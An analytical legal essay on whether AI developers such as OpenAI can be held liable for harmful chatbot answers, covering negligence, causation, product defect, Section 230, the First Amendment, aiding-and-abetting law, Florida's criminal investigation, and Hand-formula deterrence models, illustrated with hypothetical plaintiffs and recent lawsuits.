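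OpenAI also wants a Canadian court to decide the Tumbler Ridge cases. It argues that British Columbia's interest in the tragedy "far outweighs" California's interest in regulating local companies, Weichel reports. Moving the cases could save OpenAI a lot of money, because Canadian courts outside Quebec require proof of negligence even when the plaintiff blames a defective product, and they cap damages for pain and suffering.

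### Carelessness, causation and the user's crime

Maya and Ruth can both make a decent case that the developer was careless, since its testers had found the problem and it released the model anyway. Sam Nelson's parents have a similar argument if, as they allege, an earlier version of ChatGPT refused to answer questions that a later version answered. Ruth's case would be weaker if Cole had hidden his purpose well, because the law requires reasonable care, and a company that takes such care will still sometimes be deceived.

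The two cases differ more on cause in fact. Maya wanted a safe answer and would probably have followed one, which would have prevented her injury. Ruth has to show that Cole would have given up or failed if the chatbot had refused. OpenAI was contesting cause in fact as well as duty when it said that ChatGPT gave the Florida State gunman publicly available facts.

Ruth also has to prove on the balance of probabilities that a refusal would have prevented her injury, which creates a gap in deterrence. Suppose that a chatbot helps ten attackers, each of whom injures one person, and that refusals would have stopped three of them, but nobody can tell which three. Each victim can show only a 30% chance that a refusal would have prevented the injury, so all ten lose, and the developer pays nothing for the three injuries it caused. If refusals would have stopped six, all ten victims could win, and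 the developer would pay for four injuries it didn't cause.

The wording of the causation test differs between states. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. This is usually no easier to satisfy than the "but for" test, because under California's standard jury instructions, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The exception is a case with two causes, each of which would have been enough alone.

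A developer will then argue that the user's own choice broke the chain of causation. OpenAI has already made this argument in a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly advised him on methods. Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that OpenAI attributes the boy's actions to his misuse of ChatGPT. This argument is weak against Maya because she used the chatbot to avoid hurting herself, though a jury could still reduce her award for not asking a pharmacist.

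The deliberate crime is a more serious obstacle for Ruth. Courts often treat such a crime as a new cause that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. However, they generally make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken lock can be liable for a burglary, because locks are meant to keep burglars out. The same reasoning helps Ruth, because the main reason not to help strangers make weapons is that one of them may use the weapon on somebody.

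If she gets that far, Cole's guilt may reduce the developer's liability less than one would expect. Florida normally uses proportionate liability, so the developer would pay only for its own share of the fault. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a Walmart car park, the Florida Supreme Court refused to let a negligent business shift part of the damages to the criminal. The legislature changed the rule for property owners in 2023. If the old rule still covers other companies, OpenAI could owe the Florida State victims all that a jury awards for their losses.

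### Whether a chatbot is a defective product

Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas is awkward for a case about harmful instructions, because an instruction is information. She cited *James v. Meow Media* (2002), in which a federal appeals court considered claims that video games, films and internet material had led someone to kill, and held that the ideas they conveyed were not products. Ruth would have to argue that the defect was something else, perhaps a missing filter or refusals that weakened over a long conversation.

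Conway also drew on a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The trial court accepted that the app was a product because the claim did not depend on any idea the app expressed. Maya's and Ruth's claims do depend on what the chatbot wrote, since neither would have been hurt without the dangerous text.

The plaintiffs' best reply is that a chatbot, unlike a book or film, writes a new answer to each question, and its developer can decide in advance which kinds of question it should refuse. That decision looks a lot like a design choice. Conway's comment that design defects made the harmful conversations possible supports this argument. Taken literally, though, the comment would make almost every dangerous answer a design defect and leave little of the rule that ideas are not products.

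Other courts have disagreed about whether similar software is a product. A California judge found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge examined social media platforms feature by feature, according to National Law Review. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its California filings, and it told the Florida court that ChatGPT is not a product. Ayanian observes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, so OpenAI has a real chance of winning on this point.

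If a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff still has to prove that its design was defective. Courts use two main tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Raine's parents rely on this test, according to Ayanian. It also helps Maya, since people who ask about a safe dose don't expect the answer to poison them. It would help her less if chatbots became notorious for medical mistakes, because consumers would then expect less safety.

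The test fits Ruth's case poorly because the chatbot did what its user wanted. She would still be allowed to sue, since Florida extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted in *Garcia*.

The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. Many states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have prevented or reduced the harm. Florida's Supreme Court has declined to require this. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

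National Law Review suggests that AI models may not fit this analysis. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that developers have no precise idea why a model chooses certain words over others. A plaintiff therefore can't point to a faulty line of code. This seems a smaller problem than it sounds, because she can instead propose an extra filter or find a competing model that refuses the same question. Comparisons like NBC News's tests would help her, since one OpenAI model refused every dangerous request and several others complied with many.

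The harder argument concerns over-refusal. Suppose a filter blocked nearly all dangerous answers about medicines but also blocked 1% of legitimate questions. If 40 million people each asked ChatGPT one health question a day, about 400,000 would get no answer, and some would be worse off. Maya would do better to argue that the developer should have made the answers more accurate. Ruth's position is stronger here than on most other elements, because very few people have a good reason to ask a chatbot how to make a weapon.

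A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. In *Garcia*, Conway explained that the missing warning must have caused the injury, so a plaintiff who ignored the label normally loses. She allowed the claim because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Maya would need to show that a clearer warning would have sent her to a pharmacist, and the developer would point to any disclaimer it already displayed. The claim is nearly useless to Ruth, because Cole already knew that weapons are dangerous and she never saw the chatbot. A call to the police might have saved her, but a claim based on the failure to make one would depend on the disputed question of duty.

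### Practising medicine without a licence

Every US state prohibits practising medicine without a licence. Maya could argue that the developer broke this law through its chatbot, which considered her circumstances and told her what dose to take. She would be trying to establish negligence per se, the rule in many states that breaking a safety law can itself prove carelessness. Conway let Garcia pursue a similar claim under a Florida statute on sexual conduct and minors.

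Maya's first difficulty is showing that the chatbot practised medicine. Publishers of medical books don't need a licence, and a general description of a drug's effects is much like what those books contain. A personal schedule for coming off a medication, which Bowen Wan's parents allege ChatGPT produced, looks more like a doctor's work. A court would also have to decide whether a law written for human practitioners covers a company that runs software.

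The missing licence must also be connected to the injury. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient claimed that treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor had paralysed her. New York's highest court held that his lack of a licence did not show he had treated her carelessly. The state legislature later changed the rule, but the court's objection is reasonable. If a licensed doctor would have given Maya the same answer, a licence would not have protected her.

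A plaintiff may do better by claiming that the chatbot posed as a professional. Garcia identified characters labelled as therapists, and Conway accepted this as an example of deceptive conduct. Conway noted that Garcia had not specifically alleged that her son believed these characters were licensed, but the deception claim survived because Garcia did allege that he thought the characters were real. A developer could avoid this kind of liability by making its chatbot state clearly that it isn't a doctor, without improving its advice.

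### The coordinated California cases

Many of the suits against OpenAI are now in one proceeding in the Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition in February to coordinate twelve cases from several counties. Lawyers call it JCCP 5431, after California's procedure for putting similar suits before one judge. OpenAI supported the petition, while Raine's father and a bank that is suing OpenAI opposed it.

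Murphy paused the cases, including arguments over whether the complaints stated a proper claim, until a judge took charge of the group. He did not rule on whether any claim was valid. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that the state's Judicial Council then ordered the cases coordinated in San Francisco. The litigation was still going on in December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* said the families were learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

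Most of the original cases concern suicide, delusions and emotional dependence. The petitioners blame features such as ChatGPT's memory, flattery and imitation of empathy. Some also say that it told people how to harm themselves. James Gates's lawyers expect his suit, which alleges that ChatGPT helped a user poison him, to join the group along with three others, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The California judge could then have to decide what OpenAI owes to the victim of a user's alleged crime.

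A federal judge may rule before the state courts do. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he did not expect the state cases to resolve every claim in the federal suit. The ruling was procedural, and he did not find that OpenAI owed the mother a duty.

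OpenAI supported coordinating the lawsuits, but coordination has increased its risk in one respect, because the plaintiffs can share the cost of experts and of searching OpenAI's documents. If that work cost $2 million, a family suing alone might give up, but twenty families would pay $100,000 each. The developer would then have to take seriously the claims from more of the injuries.

### Consumer-protection suits by the states

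In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Rinkerman lists ten counts in the complaint. Four allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices under the state's consumer-protection law. The others are negligence, gross negligence, two forms of strict product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, Texas and West Virginia announced their own suits in October.

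According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main accusation in those eight suits is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states cite violence, suicide and dangerous medical advice, and they point out that some of ChatGPT's safeguards are easy to get around. They also accuse OpenAI of creating a false impression of safety through its nonprofit status, its app's minimum age, and an unkept promise to devote more computing power to safety.

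These claims avoid several of the problems that Ruth faces. A private plaintiff under Florida's statute must prove a deceptive or unfair act, causation and actual damages, as Conway explained in *Garcia*. A state can generally obtain penalties or a court order by proving that a company's statements were likely to mislead consumers. It doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT's answer caused a particular injury, or that an attacker couldn't have found the same information on a website. It can also act over drug synthesis, where no victim may come forward. Florida will probably still have to prove injury and causation for its negligence and strict liability counts.

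The size of the penalty could depend on how a court counts violations. Florida's consumer-protection law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted 1,000 misleading statements, the maximum would be $10 million, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $10 billion. People like Ruth might receive none of that money.

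Claims about false promises may do little to deter harmful outputs, because a company can comply by promising less. OpenAI could stop describing ChatGPT as safe without changing the model. That would cost it some business, since schools and companies want assurances before they buy, but it might be cheaper than fixing the problem. Florida's unfairness counts are harder to avoid this way, because a practice can be unfair even if the company never lied about it. The states can also seek a court order requiring specific safeguards, which injured plaintiffs suing for damages usually don't. The effect of such an order on harmful instructions would depend on its terms, and part of what Florida seeks concerns the collection of young children's data, which has little to do with weapons or drugs.

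## Free speech, immunity and criminal intent

Ruth, whom Cole injured with a weapon that a chatbot helped him make, could prove that the chatbot's answer caused her injury and still lose her lawsuit against the developer. The developer could claim immunity under Section 230 or argue that the First Amendment protects the answer. If she accuses it of helping Cole commit a crime, it can reply that nobody at the company knew about him or wanted him to succeed. A developer that wins early on immunity or free speech also avoids discovery, so these defences can remove most of a lawsuit's pressure.

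### Section 230 and who wrote the answer

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when websites mostly carried messages their users had written. It bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user posts instructions for making a poison, a victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook. A company has no such immunity for information it helped create or develop.

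A chatbot's answer draws on web pages in the training data, the user's question and the developer's own adjustments to the model, so it isn't obvious who provided it. Henderson and colleagues argue that immunity is likely to depend on how the system produced the answer. Suppose Maya, who asked a chatbot how much of one medicine she could take with another, had received a sentence copied from a medical website. The developer would then resemble a search engine, which courts have generally treated as immune. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google even though an automatic excerpt in its search results had wrongly linked a man to a sexual offence.

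However, copying isn't always safe. Henderson and colleagues mention a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a website's list of things to avoid. The website's advice was sound, but the system made it dangerous by removing the context. A court might well hold the company behind the system responsible.

Immunity is harder to judge when a chatbot searches the web and summarises what it finds, as many now do. If Maya's chatbot accurately repeated a website's mistake, the developer could plausibly argue that the website provided the information. If the chatbot combined two pages into a dose that neither recommended, the dangerous information would have come from the chatbot. The claim to immunity is weakest when the model composes an answer without retrieving anything, as ChatGPT presumably did in many of the conversations that people are suing over.

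Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, compares chatbots to bloggers. Under Section 230, a blogger is immune if he copies someone else's defamatory post from the internet, but not if he writes a new one, even if he took each word from a different web page. The lawyer Jess Miers has argued that chatbots rely on other people's content enough to qualify for immunity. But the two members of Congress who wrote the statute have said they don't think it covers chatbots, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court argument in 2023.

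Recent rulings on social media also favour plaintiffs. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a decision by a California judge, Carolyn Kuhl, that Section 230 protects a platform's choices about what to publish but not its design choices, such as weak age checks. A federal appeals court went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous challenge. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression. If recommending somebody else's video counts as the company's expression, composing a chatbot's answer should too. However, other appeals courts have granted immunity for recommendations. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) describes the law on chatbots as unsettled, partly because the user's prompt shapes the answer.

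Vandana Joshi's lawyers expected OpenAI to raise this defence in the Florida State University case. According to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*, they argue in their complaint that ChatGPT differs from an ordinary platform because it generates the content itself. They are probably right about newly written answers.

Henderson and colleagues worry that the immunity discourages developers from making their models' answers safer. A developer has a better claim to immunity if it passes on horrific material word for word than if it pays people to write safer answers and trains its model on them, because that training makes the output look more like the developer's own work. This is a problem for AI search products, whose makers could choose to quote sources instead of writing safer summaries. It matters less for an ordinary chatbot, because its developer has little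 hope of immunity anyway and so loses almost no protection by improving the answers.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

The First Amendment restricts the government, and the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that awarding damages for speech under state law is a form of government restriction. OpenAI can therefore raise the First Amendment as a defense when a private plaintiff, such as a widow, sues it.

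In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue that freedom of speech should generally protect what chatbots write. They accept that a model has no rights of its own, so they rely on the rights of developers and users. A developer selects the training data and adjusts the model's answers, much as a publisher sets up a newspaper to produce reliable reporting. They admit that this argument is harder to apply to text that nobody at the company planned or saw. Users also have a right to speak, and many use chatbots to draft their own writing.

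Volokh and colleagues put most weight on the user's right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and didn't need to find that a foreign government had any. Readers likewise have a protected interest in the works of dead authors such as Aristotle. They give the example of a state that bans chatbots from criticising the government, which would injure readers whoever the speaker was.

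The law professor Peter Salib disagrees, arguing in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a chatbot answers a question. The developer built the model to express almost any idea, including many that its employees have never considered or would reject, and the user asked because he wanted something he hadn't thought of himself. In his view, a corporation's speech rights come from the people in it, so it can't acquire a right that none of them has. Salib compares developers to parents, who strongly shape how a child talks but are not the speakers of what the child says.

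The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Salib accepts that people have an interest in reading a chatbot's answers and in using it as a writing tool. But he thinks the Constitution protects those interests less strongly than it protects speech itself, so courts should apply a more lenient test to safety rules. Volokh and colleagues would generally apply the ordinary free speech rules, which are strict about restrictions based on content.

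*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) answers the argument from listeners by comparing AI output to a falling tree, which doesn't speak just because someone hears it. The comparison is not very persuasive, since a falling tree gives the listener no argument to consider or fact to check. Salib's point about developers is stronger, but it fits harmful instructions less well than most output. Developers may not care what a model calls its favourite number, but they write policies on weapons and drugs and train the model to follow them, so its answers on these subjects reflect the company's decisions more than usual.

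However, emphasising those decisions is risky for a developer. If it claims the answer as its own editorial judgement, it can hardly argue that someone else provided the information, as Section 230 immunity requires. It would also find it harder to present a dangerous answer as an accident.

The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether AI output is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Volokh notes that three other justices raised similar doubts. At an early stage of the *Garcia* case, the judge declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

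Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, distinguishes rules aimed at a viewpoint from rules that apply whatever the speaker's opinion. Damages for telling someone how to make a weapon don't depend on the speaker's viewpoint, so they are easier to defend than a ban on criticising the government. They do depend on what the text contains, so a court could still examine them closely.

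Even if chatbots have the same free-speech protection as human authors, that protection has exceptions, including one for speech integral to a crime. A court could therefore assume that ChatGPT's answers are speech and turn to the cases on human-written instructions.

### Earlier cases on published instructions

In 1993 James Perry murdered three people for money after preparing with a 130-page manual for contract killers, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) recount in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin conceded that it had intended the book to train murderers but argued that the First Amendment protected it.

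The trial judge agreed with Paladin, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1997. The Supreme Court had held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that the government can't punish someone for advocating crime unless the speech is meant and likely to produce imminent lawless action. The appeals court decided that this rule protects advocacy but not detailed instruction. It described the manual as so thorough that it was "as if the instructor were literally present". The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Murder By the Book* reports that the Supreme Court refused to hear Paladin's appeal. The parties settled before a jury decided the case.

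The ruling helps Ruth less than its outcome suggests. The judges warned that the First Amendment might sometimes prevent liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that a reader could misuse information. They didn't have to decide what more a plaintiff must prove, because Paladin had conceded its intent, which an AI developer is unlikely to do.

The *Rice* judges relied on *United States v. Barnett* (1982), in which another federal appeals court held that someone who publishes instructions for making illegal drugs has no automatic First Amendment defence to a charge of aiding and abetting. The ruling helps a state that wants to act against such instructions, but prosecutors must still prove the publisher's intent.

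Maya's case is more like *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on a reference book to choose wild mushrooms, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court rejected their claims against the publisher. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts, partly because such a duty would discourage publishing.

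Maya can point out that a developer trains and tests its model, whereas Putnam neither wrote nor edited the mushroom book. The chatbot also answered a question about her own medicines, as a pharmacist would, while the book gave every reader the same text. The judges in *Winter* suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

The decision left open liability for fraudulent, intentional or malicious misstatements. Volokh infers that an AI company might be liable if it takes no reasonable steps after someone reports that its model keeps giving a specific false answer. Such a rule would give developers a good reason to correct reported errors but little reason to look for others.

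*Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987) concerned a 14-year-old boy who died after apparently trying a dangerous sexual practice described in the magazine. A jury awarded damages, but a federal appeals court reversed the verdict because the article didn't incite anyone to try the practice and repeatedly warned against it. The court considered only incitement because that was the theory the plaintiffs had taken to trial.

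OpenAI has said that ChatGPT encouraged nothing illegal before the Florida State University shooting. That would be a good reply to an incitement claim like the one in *Herceg*. But Paladin's manual would have been just as useful to Perry if its tone had been neutral, and under *Rice*, a detailed answer could create liability without any encouragement if the plaintiff could prove intent.

A chatbot is more like an instructor in the room than the manual was, because Cole can describe what went wrong and ask what to do next. He could also type that he wants to hurt somebody before asking for help, whereas Paladin never met Perry. If a human chemist read that message and answered it, a jury could easily infer that the chemist meant to help him.

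The same inference doesn't work for a developer whose employees never saw the message. Salib argues that the answer lacks full First Amendment protection because it has no human author. For the same reason, Ruth has nobody whose intent she can prove. Henderson and colleagues recognise this problem and conclude that nobody may be liable for some harmful output.

### Aiding and abetting after Twitter v. Taamneh

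The Supreme Court made these claims harder in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for ISIS had killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that allows claims against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms and that their algorithms had recommended its posts.

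The Court unanimously rejected the claim. ISIS had used the same features as everybody else, the algorithms treated its posts like any others, and the plaintiffs could not show a real connection between the platforms and the nightclub attack. The justices held that liability required conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing. They added that the case might have been different if the companies had deliberately promoted a terrorist group's content, and that a plaintiff could need to prove less knowledge where the help was more direct. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court applied similar reasoning to gun manufacturers accused of helping traffickers.

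Suppose a developer has 100 million users and one in 100,000 is planning violence. The developer can be nearly certain that about 1,000 of its users are dangerous without knowing who they are. Under *Taamneh*, this general knowledge probably isn't enough to make it liable for aiding them. The developer will also point out that it trained the model to refuse such people, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to help them.

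Henderson and colleagues therefore predicted that *Rice* and *Taamneh* would exclude liability "in all but the most extreme AI cases". They suggested that a company might be liable if it told its staff to reward the model for always being helpful, made no exception for criminal requests, and so improved the model's ability to assist with crimes. They thought that someone who modifies a model specifically for criminal use could also be liable, as could a company that learns of specific crimes and deliberately avoids finding out more.

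The prediction seems right for most cases, but *Taamneh* is an imperfect match because Twitter carried messages that ISIS members had written, while a chatbot can write the plan itself. That help is much more direct, and the Court said directness matters. Ruth could argue that a developer with strong evidence about one user should be liable even if it didn't know exactly what he would do.

### What the 2026 lawsuits claim

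Joshi's lawyers appear to have avoided the problem. *Alleged FSU shooter was 'co-conspiring' with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges* (Waagmeester, 2026) describes a negligence claim against OpenAI, a much milder accusation than conspiracy. News4JAX's (2026) list of Joshi's claims includes none for aiding and abetting, and the only deliberate wrong on it, battery, is alleged against the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner. None of the ten counts in Florida's civil suit against OpenAI is for aiding and abetting either.

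These choices only weakly support the prediction by Henderson and colleagues. Lawyers tend to plead what they can prove, and they seem to think carelessness is easier to prove than intent. But they may also prefer negligence claims for other reasons, such as because insurance often excludes intentional wrongdoing. Testing the prediction properly would require a judge to rule on an aiding-and-abetting claim over a user's crime.

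The Tumbler Ridge shooting comes closer to an extreme case, because OpenAI's reviewers knew about a particular user, whereas the platforms in *Taamneh* had no such knowledge. The plaintiffs would need to show that OpenAI helped her while it knew what she was planning. But OpenAI banned her, and any later help came through the second account, which the company says it missed. If so, it did not know that she was the one receiving that help. Internal records might contradict the company, for example by showing that someone there had linked the two accounts before the attack.

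Plaintiffs who sue for negligence may still have to address the developer's state of mind. Volokh considers it unresolved whether the First Amendment protects accurate information that criminals can misuse. He thinks courts might allow liability for distributing it knowingly but are unlikely to allow it for distributing it negligently. A judge who applied that view to Joshi's suit could require her to prove that the developer acted knowingly, even though her complaint alleges negligence.

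Much therefore depends on whether the judge treats Joshi's claim as one about speech. Law360 reports that she has told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. That argument fits her complaint that OpenAI failed to alert anyone about the gunman, because failing to call the police isn't speech. It is less convincing for her complaint that ChatGPT gave him information about guns and timing. However, the complaint about failing to alert anyone is also the one most vulnerable to OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn.

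A liability rule that requires proof of intent would hardly change how large developers behave, since they already don't want their users to kill people. The harm comes from carelessness and commercial pressure, which such a rule doesn't cover. A rule that requires proof of knowledge would have more effect, but it could also discourage testing.

### Florida's criminal investigation

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that state prosecutors were investigating OpenAI over the university shooting, after an initial review of Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). OpenAI said it was not responsible for the shooting (Fortune, 2026).

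Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier's comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that ChatGPT is not a person. Florida's standard jury instructions require a helper to have consciously intended the crime. A corporation acts through its people, so prosecutors would normally have to find somebody at OpenAI who had that intent. It is very unlikely that anyone there wanted a shooting at Florida State.

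Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also requested organisation charts and lists of the employees working on ChatGPT on three dates, including the day of the shooting. These records could show who was responsible for safety and what they knew, but they would be better evidence of carelessness than of a wish to help a killer.

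A manslaughter charge would fit such evidence better. Florida's statute covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", which is far worse than ordinary carelessness but doesn't require an intent to kill. Words alone can sometimes support a similar charge. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, which Henderson and colleagues discuss, Massachusetts courts upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of a woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. However, she knew him and knew what he was about to do. Prosecutors in Florida would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the deaths.

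Florida has charged a company over deaths before. In 1999 prosecutors accused SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance firm, of murder and manslaughter after a plane crash that killed 110 people. They dropped those charges two years later, when the company pleaded no contest to a lesser offence involving hazardous waste.

Section 230 has a general exception for federal criminal law but not for state criminal law, so OpenAI could also raise it against Florida, but not against federal prosecutors. A federal statute also makes it a crime to teach someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use them in a violent federal crime. A human who answered Cole after he announced such a plan could be guilty, but a developer whose staff never read his message probably would not be.

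A conviction might cost OpenAI little in fines. Florida's standard maximum fine for a felony is $15,000, although a court can impose up to twice the defendant's gain or the victim's loss. The company has more reason to fear losing customers and government contracts and having its internal records published. Employees would have far more to fear if prosecutors charged them too, because they could go to prison.

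*Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that the investigation was still under way in September 2026. The state's civil suit is a separate case with a lower standard of proof. That month Uthmeier also said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. The proposal suggests some doubt that existing law applies to OpenAI, though he may simply want harsher punishment. A new offence couldn't be used against the company for the 2025 shooting, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

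## When the threat of damages pays for safeguards

Section 230, the First Amendment and the rules on causation all lower the chance that a developer pays damages for a harmful answer, but they don't eliminate it. A company that cares only about money will still buy a safeguard if it costs less than the damages it can expect to avoid.

### The Hand formula

In negligence cases, courts weigh the cost of a safeguard against the harm to everybody, not just the harm the company pays for. The best-known version of this test comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he could have called over two nearby tugs that had pumps.

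Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). The owner was careless if B was less than P × L. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists usually take P to be how much the precaution lowers the probability of an accident.

Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance that a chatbot's instructions lead to a $1 billion harm from 10% to 4%. The safeguard prevents $60 million of harm a year on average, which is more than it costs, so a developer that goes without it is negligent under Hand's formula.

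Juries don't do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction, quoted in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The formula is still a useful benchmark because it identifies the safeguards that a good liability rule would get developers to adopt.

### The developer's own calculation

Under strict liability, a developer that wants to maximise its profits should adopt a safeguard if

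B < q × d × min(mL, A)

- B is the yearly cost of the safeguard.
- q is the chance that victims sue and win.
- d is the fall in the yearly probability of harm.
- L is the size of the harm.
- m is the number by which the court multiplies damages (1 if it awards only compensation).
- A is the most the company can pay.

The term min(mL, A) is whichever is smaller, the award or the company's ability to pay it.

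Suppose victims in the example would sue and win 30% of the time, and the developer could pay the full $1 billion. The safeguard would then save the developer 0.3 × 0.06 × $1 billion, or $18 million a year. Because the safeguard costs $40 million, the developer doesn't adopt it, even though society would be better off if it did.

A court could change that decision by multiplying the damages by more than about 2.2. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The usual multiplier is one divided by the chance of having to pay. *Deterrence and Damages* gives the example of a violation with a 25% chance of punishment, for which the penalty would be four times the harm. With a 30% chance, the multiplier is about 3.3, and the developer would expect to save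 the full $60 million. It would then buy any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents, not only this one.

US courts usually base punitive damages on how badly the defendant behaved, so a developer that was only slightly careless will probably pay none, even if most of its victims never sue.

Negligence gives the developer a stronger reason to buy the safeguard, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that still occurs. Without the safeguard, it expects to pay 0.3 × 0.10 × $1 billion, or $30 million a year, in damages. Buying the safeguard saves the full $30 million instead of $18 million, so the multiplier only has to exceed about 1.33.

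The causation gap described earlier can remove that advantage. This safeguard would prevent six in ten harms, so each victim can show that it would probably have helped. If it cut the risk only to 6%, it would prevent four in ten, and every victim could lose for lack of that proof. Installing it would then save the developer nothing under negligence, but it would still save $12 million under strict liability.

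The formula also leaves out bad publicity. Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies that found the risk of reputational harm deters companies more than damages do. In the original example under strict liability, the developer would buy the safeguard if it also expected the safeguard to prevent more than $22 million a year in lost business.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Multiplying damages does not help when the harm already exceeds what the company can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) finds that under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and care then rises with wealth. Under negligence, an injurer starts to take full care while its assets are still smaller than the harm, because taking full care removes its liability completely.

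Ramakrishnan applies this to an AI developer with $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%.

If victims always sued and won, a developer under strict liability would buy the basic programme, which reduces its expected loss by $50 million. It would not buy the advanced programme, which costs another $40 million and saves it only another $25 million. That programme would spare everyone else about $1 billion in expected harm. Multiplying the damages by ten would not change either decision, because the developer can't lose more than the $5 billion it has.

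Ramakrishnan says that a negligence rule would give this developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes. His figures support this for the advanced programme but not the comprehensive one. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer could spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, or buy the basic programme and face a total expected cost of $60 million. If courts required the comprehensive programme, complying would cost $200 million and the basic programme would still cost only $60 million, so a purely selfish developer would choose to be negligent. If victims won only 30% of the time, it wouldn't buy even the advanced programme. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, dispute the standard view more generally, arguing that in most cases negligence does not lessen the problems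 caused by insolvent injurers and victims who don't sue.

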